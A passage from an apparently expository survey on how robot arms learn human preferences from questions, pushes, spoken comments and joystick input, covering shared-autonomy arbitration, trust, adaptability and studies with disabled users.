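All these methods can learn only about the features they are given. Suppose an owner dislikes motor noise, and her robot arm is louder when it moves fast. If the robot's only features are speed and distance from people, it will mistake her preference for quiet motions for a preference for slow ones. Asking her more questions will make it more confident in this mistake, and it will keep moving slowly even after someone fits a quieter motor.

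One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people chose between two motions and also said which feature mattered most to their choice. The robot learned faster in simulations, and participants in a driving study preferred the car trained this way to one trained on comparisons alone. Asking for reasons would expose the confusion between noise and distance only if the robot let people name a feature that wasn't on its list.

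A weighted sum can also be too rigid when the list of features is complete. It can represent "faster is better" or "slower is better", but not "medium speed is best". Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a flexible curve and tried it with people teaching a robot to play mini-golf. The curve can represent a preference for medium speed, but it does not add features missing from the list.

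Dennler and colleagues used a program to find the features. It compressed 1,000 recorded handovers into four numbers each, and 1,500 gestures into six numbers each. Such features can capture differences that no designer thought to list, but only those that appear in the recordings. For example, they would not capture how much noise the robot makes if the recordings contained only joint positions. The features also have no obvious meaning, so the robot could not easily tell its owner what it was unsure about, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot does.

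### Inconsistent answers and tired people

When two motions seem equally good, a person forced to choose answers at random. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option to avoid this. With the setting they used, a person would choose it 46 per cent of the time for identical motions, but only about 10 per cent of the time for the speed-against-distance question in the earlier example. In simulations, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. They left it out of their user study, so this evidence comes only from simulated people who follow the formula exactly.

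*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaces the choice between two motions with a slider, so people can show how strongly they prefer one. This improved learning in a driving simulation. A slider can collect more information than a yes-or-no answer, but people may use it differently, and some may move it to the end for even a slight preference.

Too many questions will also tire people and could make their later answers worse. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, measured in bits, and stop when even the best remaining question would gain less information than its penalty. In the earlier example, asking about speed and distance gains 0.72 bits the first time and only 0.16 the second. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the robot should ask once and stop. The researchers proved that this rule is optimal, and in simulations it stopped at close to the best time. But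 someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, and the right penalty may rise as the person tires.

Answering questions is less physically tiring than giving demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload with that of 12 people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot arm by moving it. Ratings of physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Physical demand accounted for most of the difference in overall workload, which was not statistically significant. Answering questions may therefore take about as much thought as demonstrating.

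### Preferences that change

The standard method assumes that the weights never change. Suppose the owner in the earlier example answers "fast" five times, then has a baby and starts to care more about distance. She would have to answer "far" five times just to bring the robot's belief back to even odds.

Some researchers let the weights depend on a hidden state of the person, such as how impatient a driver has become. A simpler remedy is to assume, before each question, a small chance that the person's preference has switched. If that chance is 5 per cent, a single "far" answer brings the robot's belief back to roughly even, however many times she has answered "fast". A single mistaken answer has the same effect, though, and in this example people make one about once in 20 answers. None of the studies by Tung, Merker, Dennler or Kim and their colleagues tested people whose preferences changed.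 Once the questions stop, the robot would also need other evidence of a change, such as pushes, spoken corrections or refusals of its advice.

As with the stop button, the robot may mistake distrust for a preference. An owner may choose the slow motion only because she expects a fast arm to drop the glass. After watching the fast arm carry a hundred glasses safely, she may choose the fast motion, although her preferences have not changed. A robot could check for this by asking which motion she would prefer if neither would drop the glass.

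## Learning preferences from pushes and from plain language

Besides answering questions, people react to robots without being asked. They push down an arm that is carrying a mug too high, or complain that the robot startled them. Both reactions are evidence about what they want, and a robot can collect this evidence while it works.

### Treating a push as evidence

Many robot arms that work near people use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. This is safe, but someone who wants the arm to carry a mug lower has to keep holding it down until the movement ends.

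Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that people usually push an arm because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward function the arm should be using. Their robot still gives way, but it also learns:

1. It bends its planned path smoothly around the point where the person pushed, and treats the result as the path the person wants.
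2. It adds up each feature, such as height above the table, along both paths.
3. It changes each preference weight in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

The third step uses this rule:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

In a made-up example, the robot gives height a weight of 0 and plans a path that averages 40 cm above the table, but its owner wants 20 cm. She pushes down briefly, and the bent path averages 35 cm. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new weight is 0 + 0.2 × (35 − 40) = −1, so height now lowers a path's score. If each unit of weight moves the best path by 10 cm, the robot's new path averages 30 cm. A second push of the same size takes the weight to −2 and the path to 20 cm, so she stops pushing. The weight settles only because she stops,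 so it would also settle if she gave up.

The rule comes from applying the noisy-choice model to paths. The model assumes that people tend to push towards paths that score higher, and prefer small pushes to large ones. The learning rate reflects the robot's prior, so the robot learns more from each push when it is less certain of its starting weights. Because the arm has to respond while someone is still holding it, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief.

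In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) found in a simple simulation that this shortcut has little downside. They also compared a robot that learns from pushes with one that just keeps the bent path. The simulated person had to correct the learning robot fewer times to steer a cup around a laptop, because each push changed the plan for the whole route. Learned weights can also carry over within a task, so a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

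### What happened when people pushed

Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Each participant worked with the learning robot and with one that used only impedance control. People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and its motion was closer to the one they were supposed to teach.

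| Average rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Learning | Impedance control only |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 5.10 | 1.70 |
| Needed little correction | 5.10 | 1.25 |
| Worked with me | 4.80 | 1.80 |
| Predictable | 4.70 | 4.90 |

The first two differences are not surprising, since the other robot could not learn. More interestingly, participants rated the learning robot no more predictable than the other, and one said that a hard enough push seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

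The study's conditions also made learning easy. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the path they were to teach the robot. In each task, the robot had to learn only one weight, so it could not misjudge which feature a push was meant to correct.

When a robot is learning about several features at once, a push can teach it something the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident, and under the basic rule the robot learns from both changes. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that a push changes most. In a study with 12 people, this helped when both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it kept the robot from learning the wrong tilt but left it with a less accurate estimate of the right height. In both cases, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction,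 but people did not push any less.

### Pushes the robot cannot explain

Like an answer to a question, a push can concern something that isn't on the robot's list of features. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has a feature for height but not tilt. Its owner twists the cup upright, and in doing so lowers the bent path by 5 cm. The robot concludes that she wants the cup lower and drops its path to 30 cm, so she has to push it back up.

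Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its known features explain each push, and learn less when they explain it badly. The estimate is the rationality coefficient β from the noisy-choice model. Most systems fix β in advance, but here the robot works it out separately for each push:

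β = constant / (effort of the actual push − least effort that would have changed the features as much)

Effort here is the square of the force. Suppose a straight push of 10 newtons would have lowered the path by 5 cm. If the owner pushes with 11 newtons, the difference in effort is 121 − 100 = 21. If she uses 20 newtons, mostly to twist the cup, it is 400 − 100 = 300, and β is about 14 times lower. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have had no reason to push so hard in other directions. (The real calculation uses the turning forces at the arm's joints.)

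To interpret β, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. From these recordings, the robot learns how probable each value of β is when a push concerns a known feature and when it doesn't. It then scales down the update roughly in proportion to the probability that the push concerns a known feature. If that probability is 0.1, the twist lowers the planned path by 1 cm instead of 10.

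In a test with 12 more people, this robot did better than the original when participants corrected something it didn't represent, and about as well when they corrected something it did. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about tilt still doesn't straighten the cup.

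The method can also fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In another test, people guided the arm by hand to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but it had one for distance from a laptop. Some of the paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot became confident that people were trying to avoid it. More varied examples would help. The method can't tell a missing feature from a clumsy push either, since both make β low.

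Even a push with a high β can come partly from distrust. In Bajcsy and colleagues' opening example, the person pushes the mug down because it would break if it slipped from high up. The robot would learn this push as a lasting preference for low paths.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the moment when someone corrects a robot arm as another possible clue to their goal. It draws on 3,585 corrections that 120 people made at many different stages of the arm's motion. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script.

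### Using words to name what is missing

People can name a feature in a comment, whereas the robot has to infer it from a push. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which changes the robot's set of features in response to people's spoken or written corrections and learns the features' weights from demonstrations. In a test with corrections from real users, FLEX learned the intended reward function and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Participants watched the robot only in simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. Experts provided the demonstrations.

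The robot can also start the conversation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells people which features it has misunderstood before asking them to demonstrate the task again, so they don't have to work out the problem by watching it fail.

### Comments from people with paralysis

Many of the people who most need a robot arm cannot push one. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) tested spoken and written comments with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis from causes such as stroke and spinal cord injury. Participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching things for a meal in a kitchen. The robot drove and gave notifications on its own, but a person operated its arm remotely.

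The system uses comments to choose three settings: how fast the robot moves, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far it stays from the user. A language model first relates each comment to the person's background and needs, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. If someone who has had a stroke says they feel unsafe when the robot approaches on one side, the model might set a medium distance by default and a large one on that side. It then turns these conclusions into a set of yes-or-no rules that a robot can follow. The system repeats the process ten times, and a second language model picks the set with the fewest structural faults, such as a rule that leads to no valid setting. If all ten sets have faults, a person has to review them.

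Each participant tried three ways of expressing preferences, in varying order:

| | Comments | Questionnaire | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Spoke or typed freely | Chose settings for seven situations | Chose between two sets of settings |
| Average time | 6 min 16 s | 4 min 10 s | Stopped at 30 min |
| Amount of feedback | 4 to 226 words | All seven situations | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

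People rated comments as less of a burden than pairwise comparisons on every measure. The gap between comments and the questionnaire was much smaller. The questionnaire was faster and, on average, slightly less frustrating and effortful, but people rated comments as less mentally and physically demanding. Shankar and colleagues attribute the questionnaire's better frustration and effort ratings to one participant who was already exhausted from the comparisons. Their main argument against questionnaires is that someone has to write a new one for each new ability or situation.

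The study used an unusually demanding form of pairwise comparison. It paired each of the 18 options with every other, which takes 153 comparisons. A knockout tournament would find a favourite in 17 if the person answered consistently. At the participants' pace, that would take about 12 minutes, still twice as long as commenting. Choosing questions by information gain might reduce the number of comparisons further.

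Shankar and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts because people's preferences can be circular. Their example is someone who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent. These preferences need not be circular, because the person could still rank all four combinations consistently. However, a weighted sum of speed and silence couldn't represent them, because it would have to rank the fast, silent robot first.

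The study gives weaker evidence about accuracy than about burden. Two experts confirmed that the rules matched all 42 of the language model's conclusions. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules reflected what users had said and posed no practical risks, and users generally found the settings appropriate. But nobody compared these settings with those the other two methods would have produced, or ran them on a robot. Users also knew that the settings came from their own comments, which may have made them judge more generously. A stricter test would ask them to choose between their own settings and another participant's, without labels.

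All ten participants could speak or type. The system also works offline, so it does not adjust as someone gets used to the robot. The therapists pointed out that a user might eventually want fewer notifications but not think to ask.

### When a request is ambiguous

People also leave out details that seem obvious to them. "Help me with the laundry" could mean lifting the detergent or picking up a sock. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that interprets such requests by comparing what a person does alone with what they have asked it to do.

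A model that processes images and text watches the person and rates each task on 15 demands, such as strength, bending and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands distinguish the tasks that the person hands over. After an ambiguous request, the robot lists possible tasks and gives each one two scores: how relevant it is to what is going on, and how much it resembles tasks the person usually delegates. It multiplies the two and suggests the tasks with the highest results. If picking up the sock scores 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for preference, its total is 0.54. Fetching the detergent, with 0.8 and 0.3, gets only 0.24. (These numbers are made up.)

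The researchers tested the system on videos of three imagined users. The first asked for help with reaching high, the second with bending and the third with heavy lifting. All three then made the same request about the laundry. Each user had ten trials. In 9, 10 and 10 of them respectively, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions was both useful and suited to the user. Without the preference score, neither suggestion involved reaching high in seven of the first user's trials, and neither involved heavy lifting in six of the third user's.

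Producing suggestions took about a minute on average. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but was right in fewer trials (8, 10 and 7). The imagined users were also unrealistically consistent, and the researchers decided which suggestions counted as good. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet tested whether the robot correctly guesses what real users mean.

Whether people delegate a task to the robot, like whether they press the stop button, depends on their trust in it as well as their preferences. If an owner carries the wine glasses herself only because she doubts the robot's gripper, this system learns not to offer to carry them, so she may never see that the gripper is good enough. People may also keep a task for themselves because they want to stay in control.

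### When several people disagree

A household or hospital robot often has to please several people. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) point out in *StARS* that averaging people's opinions can hide disagreement. If half of a family rates serving food near the dog 5 out of 5 and the other half rates it 1, the average is 3, a rating nobody gave.

StARS predicts each person's ratings separately, using a method from film and product recommendation systems. It uses patterns shared across people, so it needs only a few ratings from each person. In one of its two datasets, 444 people each gave about 21 ratings on whether a robot's action would be appropriate in a living room. Predicting individual ratings worked better than using the same prediction for everyone. A robot that can predict that two people will disagree still needs a way to decide what to do when both are in the room.

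Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, tries to resolve conflicts between users' preferences by weighing arguments. For example, a caregiver might want a patient to exercise more while the patient resists. The robot represents each person's preferences and reasons, and its own observations, as arguments. Each argument starts with a score for its importance. The robot then adjusts the arguments' strengths for how they affect one another and decides based on the results. Anyone can add an argument later without retraining the system.

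This makes the reasons for a decision easier to inspect and challenge than a single averaged score would. Choosing the starting scores is hard. Civit and colleagues have a method to derive them from the order in which a person ranks their own arguments, but two separate rankings can't show whether the patient's most important reason should outweigh the caregiver's. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person, and in a hospital that is partly an ethical and legal question. The researchers have applied the framework to a robot that assesses frailty in older adults and plan to test it in user studies.

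### Comparing pushes, words and answers

None of these studies compared all three kinds of feedback on the same task, but their strengths differ clearly.

| | Push | Comment | Pairwise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | How to change the current motion | Reasons, exceptions and missing features | Which of two motions is better overall |
| Common misreading | The robot learns from an accidental change | The robot misjudges a vague remark | The robot credits the wrong feature |
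| Cost to the person | Strength, and being within reach | Being able to speak or type | Watching two motions for every answer |

A push is the quickest way to correct a motion that is going wrong, and it can give the robot more information than the single bit it gets from a person's choice between two motions. Asking for such choices is slower, but the robot can pick questions that separate the features it is unsure about. Words distinguish distrust from preference most directly, because an owner can say "you'll drop it" or "I like to carry that one".

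Combining the three would make sense, but *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier methods for combining several kinds of feedback needed either prior information about the possible tasks or another round of reinforcement learning, which is hard to do while someone is holding the arm. A simpler approach is to use one kind of feedback to prompt another. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot handling something with a person should stop when none of its known features explains a push, and ask what the person meant.

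## Sharing control of a robot arm with its user

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick has to control it the whole time, unlike someone who corrects a moving arm with a brief push. A basic joystick moves only forwards, backwards and sideways, while assistive arms often have six or seven joints. To grasp a cup, the hand also has to reach it at an angle that lets the hand close around it. Without help, steering the arm is slow and tedious, and some grasps are almost impossible.

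In shared autonomy, the robot estimates a simple preference (which object the person wants now) and supplies part of the movement to reach it. It also needs a rule for how much weight to give its own command and the person's, which roboticists call *arbitration*.

### Working out the target

Suppose there are two cups on the table, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user wants each one. The user moves the joystick forwards and slightly left. A user who wanted the left cup would make this movement with probability 0.8, and one who wanted the right cup would make it with probability 0.3, perhaps by overshooting. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the left cup and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the right. Dividing 0.40 by the total, 0.55, gives a new probability of 0.73 for the left cup. A second such movement raises it to 0.88.

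Probabilities like 0.8 and 0.3 come from a model of how people steer. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) applies the noisy-choice model to whole paths, so that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its penalty rises. If the penalty is the path's length, the robot can compare detours. Suppose the hand has moved 20 cm. The left cup was 50 cm from the starting point and is now 32 cm away, so this route to it is 52 cm long, a detour of 2 cm. The right cup was 40 cm away and is now 30 cm away, so the detour is 10 cm. If every 10 cm of detour makes a path about 2.7 times less probable, the robot gives the left cup a probability of 0.69, even though the right cup is nearer to the hand.

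Dragan and Srinivasa used recordings of eight people steering a robot to compare this method, which infers the target from the path, with always guessing the nearest object. The path method identified the right object for much more of each movement. The target was always the farther of two objects, which put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but the path method still did better when the researchers allowed for this. The path method can go wrong when one object stands behind another, because a slight wobble makes the farther one look more likely. Some people also moved one joint at a time, which produces paths that no model based on path length would predict.

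Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that once the robot starts helping, it causes part of the arm's motion, so it shouldn't treat that motion as evidence of what the user wants. If it did, it would steer towards the left cup, observe the hand approaching that cup and become surer that the user wanted it. Their robot therefore updates its belief only from what the user does with the joystick.

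### Blending the two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a weighted average of two commands:

motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. Suppose the person pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second, while the robot would go 8 cm ahead and 6 cm to the left each second. The hand then moves 9.5 cm ahead and 1.5 cm left each second if α is 0.25, and 8.5 cm ahead and 4.5 cm left if α is 0.75.

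The usual principle is that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) measured confidence by the hand's distance from the predicted object. Confidence is zero beyond a set limit and rises steadily to 1 as the hand reaches the object. If the limit is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. This is easy to calculate, but a robot with a belief of 0.88 in the left cup would give no help while the hand is 45 cm away. The robot can also be very confident about the wrong object just because the hand is passing close to it. Dragan and Srinivasa note that the robot could instead use the probability of its guess as the measure of confidence.

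The researchers compared two rules for turning confidence into α. The timid rule raises α gradually and never lets the robot take over completely. The aggressive rule gives the robot full control once confidence passes a threshold. Eight students steered the robot's arm by moving their own. The researchers arranged for the robot's prediction to be right in half the tasks and wrong at first in the other half.

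The aggressive rule was slower when the robot's prediction was wrong, because people had to work against the robot to regain control, but it was faster for every participant when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that the aggressive rule saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. The figure comes from eight people and one kind of mistake, so the threshold could be very different for another task.

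People mostly preferred whichever rule was faster, but on easy tasks where the robot's prediction was correct, some chose the slightly slower timid rule because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they were no longer steering. The difficulty of the task may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one, which used a complicated simulated task, people preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do everything. In another, people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for jobs like grasping an object, which took about as long either way.

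The 2013 article concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user. One hand-written rule can't easily cover all of these factors. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) reports that such rules are hard to set without making them too timid or too aggressive, and proposes learning the blend from people's interactions with the robot.

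### Planning for every possible target

A robot that must pick one target before it can help will often wait too long, especially on a crowded table. Javdani and colleagues' robot plans for all the possible targets at once. For each movement it could make, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching each object, then averages these costs, weighting each by how likely it believes that object is the target. It chooses the movement with the lowest average.

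Suppose the two cups are 24 cm ahead of the hand, one 18 cm to the left and the other 18 cm to the right. The robot can move the hand 5 cm straight ahead or 5 cm directly towards the left cup. Moving straight ahead leaves the hand 26.2 cm from each cup. Moving towards the left cup leaves it 25 cm from that cup and 29 cm from the right one.

| Belief in the left cup | Average distance left after moving ahead | Average distance left after moving towards the left cup |
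|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 26.2 cm | 27.0 cm |
| 0.73 | 26.2 cm | 26.1 cm |
| 0.88 | 26.2 cm | 25.5 cm |

At first, the robot goes straight ahead, which is useful whichever cup the person wants. After the person moves the joystick left once, going straight and turning left are about equally good, and after a second leftward movement, turning left is clearly better. In the real system, the cost function also includes a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the robot's action and the user's command, so the robot still takes account of the joystick when it is sure of the target.

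This problem is a POMDP in which the target is the hidden part, and solving it exactly would take far too long. *Hindsight optimisation* is a shortcut that plans as if the robot will learn the true target right after its next movement. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the user's joystick input already provides information and people would probably find such movements frustrating.

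They compared their planner with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Participants used each system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, controlling horizontal movement with one joystick and height with another. Both systems used the same method to infer the target. People grasped the objects significantly faster with the planner and gave significantly less input.

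On average, participants preferred blending to the planner, even though blending was slower. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would want to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and the planner 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the planner, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant. Participants also felt more in control with blending. One recognised that the planner was a little faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

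People used the planner in two ways that the averages don't show. Some people who liked it let it do most of the work and touched the joystick only to correct its course. People who preferred blending often pushed against the planner, which suggests that it was approaching objects in a way they did not want. The planner scored motions almost entirely by distance, so learning how each user wants the arm to move might reduce this conflict. Practice could also help, as one participant disliked the planner at first but came to prefer it slightly.

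The study doesn't show that the time savings came from planning for several targets. The blending system measured confidence by distance, so it gave no help at the start of each reach, whereas the planner helped immediately. A blending system that based α on its belief might have reduced the difference somewhat.

### Where trust is missing

In both systems, the estimate of the user's preference determines where the robot tries to go and, in some versions, how much weight its command gets. Neither system estimates trust. The robot's confidence in its own guess sets α, and that confidence doesn't measure whether the user is happy to let the robot act.

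As with the stop button, the robot can therefore mistake distrust for a preference. If a user pulls the joystick back because the arm is approaching a wine glass too fast, the robot may start helping her reach the bottle next to it. A shared-control system could keep an estimate of the user's trust, as Chen and colleagues' table-clearing planner did, and take more control only as trust grew. It would then have to work out from the same few joystick movements whether the user distrusted the robot or had changed targets.

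### Guiding someone to a better target

Both systems also assume that the user has chosen the right target. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. A user may steer towards an unstable grasp, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. If the robot knows a better option, it can move towards it and see whether the user follows.

People differ in how readily they follow the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues model this as *adaptability*, the probability that someone who sees the robot heading for a different target will switch to it at the next step. The robot infers adaptability and the person's target together, considering only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for adaptability.

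Suppose the robot starts with all five values of adaptability equally likely, the disagreement is obvious, and the user keeps steering towards the original target. From the lowest adaptability to the highest, the probabilities of the user doing this are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so Bayes' rule changes the robot's belief from 0.2 for each value to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Its average estimate of adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the user had switched, it would have risen to 0.75.

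A robot carrying a table with a stubborn partner has to give way to finish the job, because the table won't move while they pull in opposite directions. When the user has a joystick instead, only the robot's actions move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for disagreement. Reaching the better target earns 11 points, reaching the other earns 10, and every step on which the robot visibly heads for a different target from the user's subtracts 0.32.

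These numbers determine how long it is worth insisting. A person with an adaptability of 0.5 holds out for two steps on average, which costs 0.64 points and gains 1. At 0.25, they hold out for four steps, which costs 1.28, so the robot does better to give in. (This rough calculation ignores the fact that people may not be sure where the robot is heading.)

Fifty-one people each used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table three times. They first chose which bottle they wanted to take, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better target for the robot. For one group, the robot used the adaptability model. For another, it always helped with the user's choice, and for a third, it always went for the other bottle.

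When the robot used the adaptability model, 9 of 16 people reached its preferred bottle on their last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. When the robot followed the user's choice, 15 of 17 people kept their own choice of bottle throughout. Trust in the adaptable robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored its users and not significantly different from trust in the one that followed their choice. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports a similar pattern when people handle objects together with a robot and when they move around one.

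In this experiment, the robot estimated only the participants' target and adaptability, and did not use their trust to set its assistance. A fixed penalty for disagreement represented any trust the robot might lose. Participants rated their trust once, in a questionnaire after the third attempt.

The trust comparison also has a flaw. The researchers warned two of the groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their commands. They did not warn the group whose robot ignored them every time, so some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise.

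Adaptability is also a poor measure of trust. The bottles were placed symmetrically and their order hardly mattered to anyone, so people may have switched because they didn't care. Someone reaching for medicine might insist on their own choice even if they trusted the arm a lot. The robot also had the correct answer, because the researchers had decided which bottle scored more. If a robot is wrong about the better target, the most adaptable users will follow it to the worse one.

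### How far the robot should rely on the person

The opposite problem is how much weight a robot should give to what a person tells it. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) treats the person's reliability as another hidden variable. An agent receives the person's suggestions about what to do next and infers how reliable the person is while it works.

The agent again uses the noisy-choice model, this time treating the adviser's rationality coefficient as unknown. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an adviser with a coefficient of 0 suggests each a third of the time. An adviser with a coefficient of 1 suggests them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and one with a coefficient of 5 almost always suggests the best action. Suppose the agent knows the values and considers these three kinds of adviser equally likely. If the adviser suggests the second-best action, the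 agent's estimate of the probability that the adviser is the most reliable kind falls from 33 to about 1 per cent. If the adviser suggests the best action, that estimate rises only to 50 per cent, because the other kinds also suggest it fairly often.

In practice, the agent is unsure about the situation as well as the adviser's reliability. A surprising suggestion can mean either that the adviser is unreliable or that the agent has missed something, so the agent updates both beliefs together. It can also ask for advice, but asking carries a penalty, and to avoid tiring people, the designer can limit how often it asks.

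Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard simulated problems. In one, an agent chases a moving opponent, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Agent's average score | Poor adviser (coefficient 1) | Good adviser (coefficient 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Makes no allowance for reliability | −13.7 | −3.3 |
| Infers reliability | −8.0 | −2.8 |

Agents that took poor advice at face value did worse than agents that got no advice, but an agent that inferred how reliable its adviser was could still benefit from poor advice. It did about as well as agents that knew the adviser's reliability from the start. However, all the advisers were simulated and followed the formula, and real people make systematic mistakes that the formula does not describe. The researchers did not test the method on a robot arm that someone was steering.

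People also differ in what they can do. If someone always leaves a bulky box for the robot, they may prefer it that way or may be unable to lift it. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, infer such abilities by simulating how the team would have behaved if the partner could or could not do certain things. They then compare the simulations with what the team did. The estimates carry over to new tasks because someone who can't lift a box in one task can't lift it in another.

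The study used 225 recorded runs of a cooking game, collected from 15 people. People often did not follow the single best plan, which made the basic method's estimates less accurate. Comparing their behaviour with a range of plausible plans gave much better estimates. The agent did not adapt to the players during the game, so the study tests only the inference.

When a person controls a robot arm with a joystick, the robot should distinguish noisy commands from poor choices, which it cannot do with only an overall reliability score. A person with a tremor may give very noisy commands and still know exactly which cup they want. The robot should smooth their movements and wait for more evidence about the target, but it has no reason to overrule their choice.

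### How much autonomy disabled users want

Many studies of shared control recruit students or roboticists, who don't need a robot arm to pick up a cup. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments try a robot arm that fed them pieces of fruit. These users shared control by making decisions rather than by steering the arm.

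In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose the piece of fruit, whether the fork should go in vertically or at a tilt, when to bring the food to their mouth, and at what angle. In the partly autonomous modes, the robot made one of the last three decisions. For example, it could judge the timing by detecting when the user's mouth was open. The researchers also showed participants the kinds of errors automation could introduce.

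Participants did not clearly prefer partial autonomy to low autonomy. Eight more people watched videos of the robot online. Their answers suggested that people may want the least autonomy when certain errors are common, but the differences were not statistically significant. People with milder limitations tended to expect more of the robot.

Despite these results, people may still care about the level of autonomy. Each partly autonomous mode saved only one decision per bite, which may not be worth the risk of a mistake near someone's face. The samples were also small enough to hide individuals with strong and opposite preferences. The safest conclusion is that designers should not assume that giving a disabled user less to do is an improvement. Dennler and colleagues cite other studies in which people felt that fully autonomous assistance reduced their agency.

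A single setting is also unlikely to suit someone all day. In a separate part of the study, participants preferred to give commands by voice when eating alone, but the web interface became more popular when they had company. Someone might likewise want more automation during a conversation and less when eating food that easily falls off the fork.

### Showing what the robot has inferred

Participants in Dragan and Srinivasa's study commented that people welcome help when they can see that the robot has understood them. With most shared-control systems, the user has to work this out from the arm's movement, which may look the same whichever of two cups the robot is reaching for until its hand is close to one of them.

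Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested whether it helps to show or tell users the robot's guess about their target. Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus used a game controller to steer a seven-jointed arm. Whenever the robot assisted, it inferred the target with the same program and blended commands in the same way. In two versions, a screen put a box around either the most likely target or every candidate, with the robot's confidence in each. In two others, a voice either named the most likely target whenever it changed or read out every candidate with a confidence above 40 per cent. Participants also tried the assistance without this feedback, and steering without assistance.

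Participants did two tasks with each version: putting bottles and condiments on shelves, and sorting three items from a cluttered table into recycling bins. In both tasks, all four displays significantly increased the proportion of time the robot's guess was right. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed. The displays did not differ significantly from one another.

Since the program was the same, the improvement must have come from the people. They could see or hear that the robot had guessed the wrong object and adjust the joystick before the arm went far. Displaying the robot's belief therefore also improves the evidence it gets from the user.

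Participants then chose their favourite version for each task:

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, all candidates with confidence | 52% | 16% |
| Screen, most likely target only | 24% | 48% |
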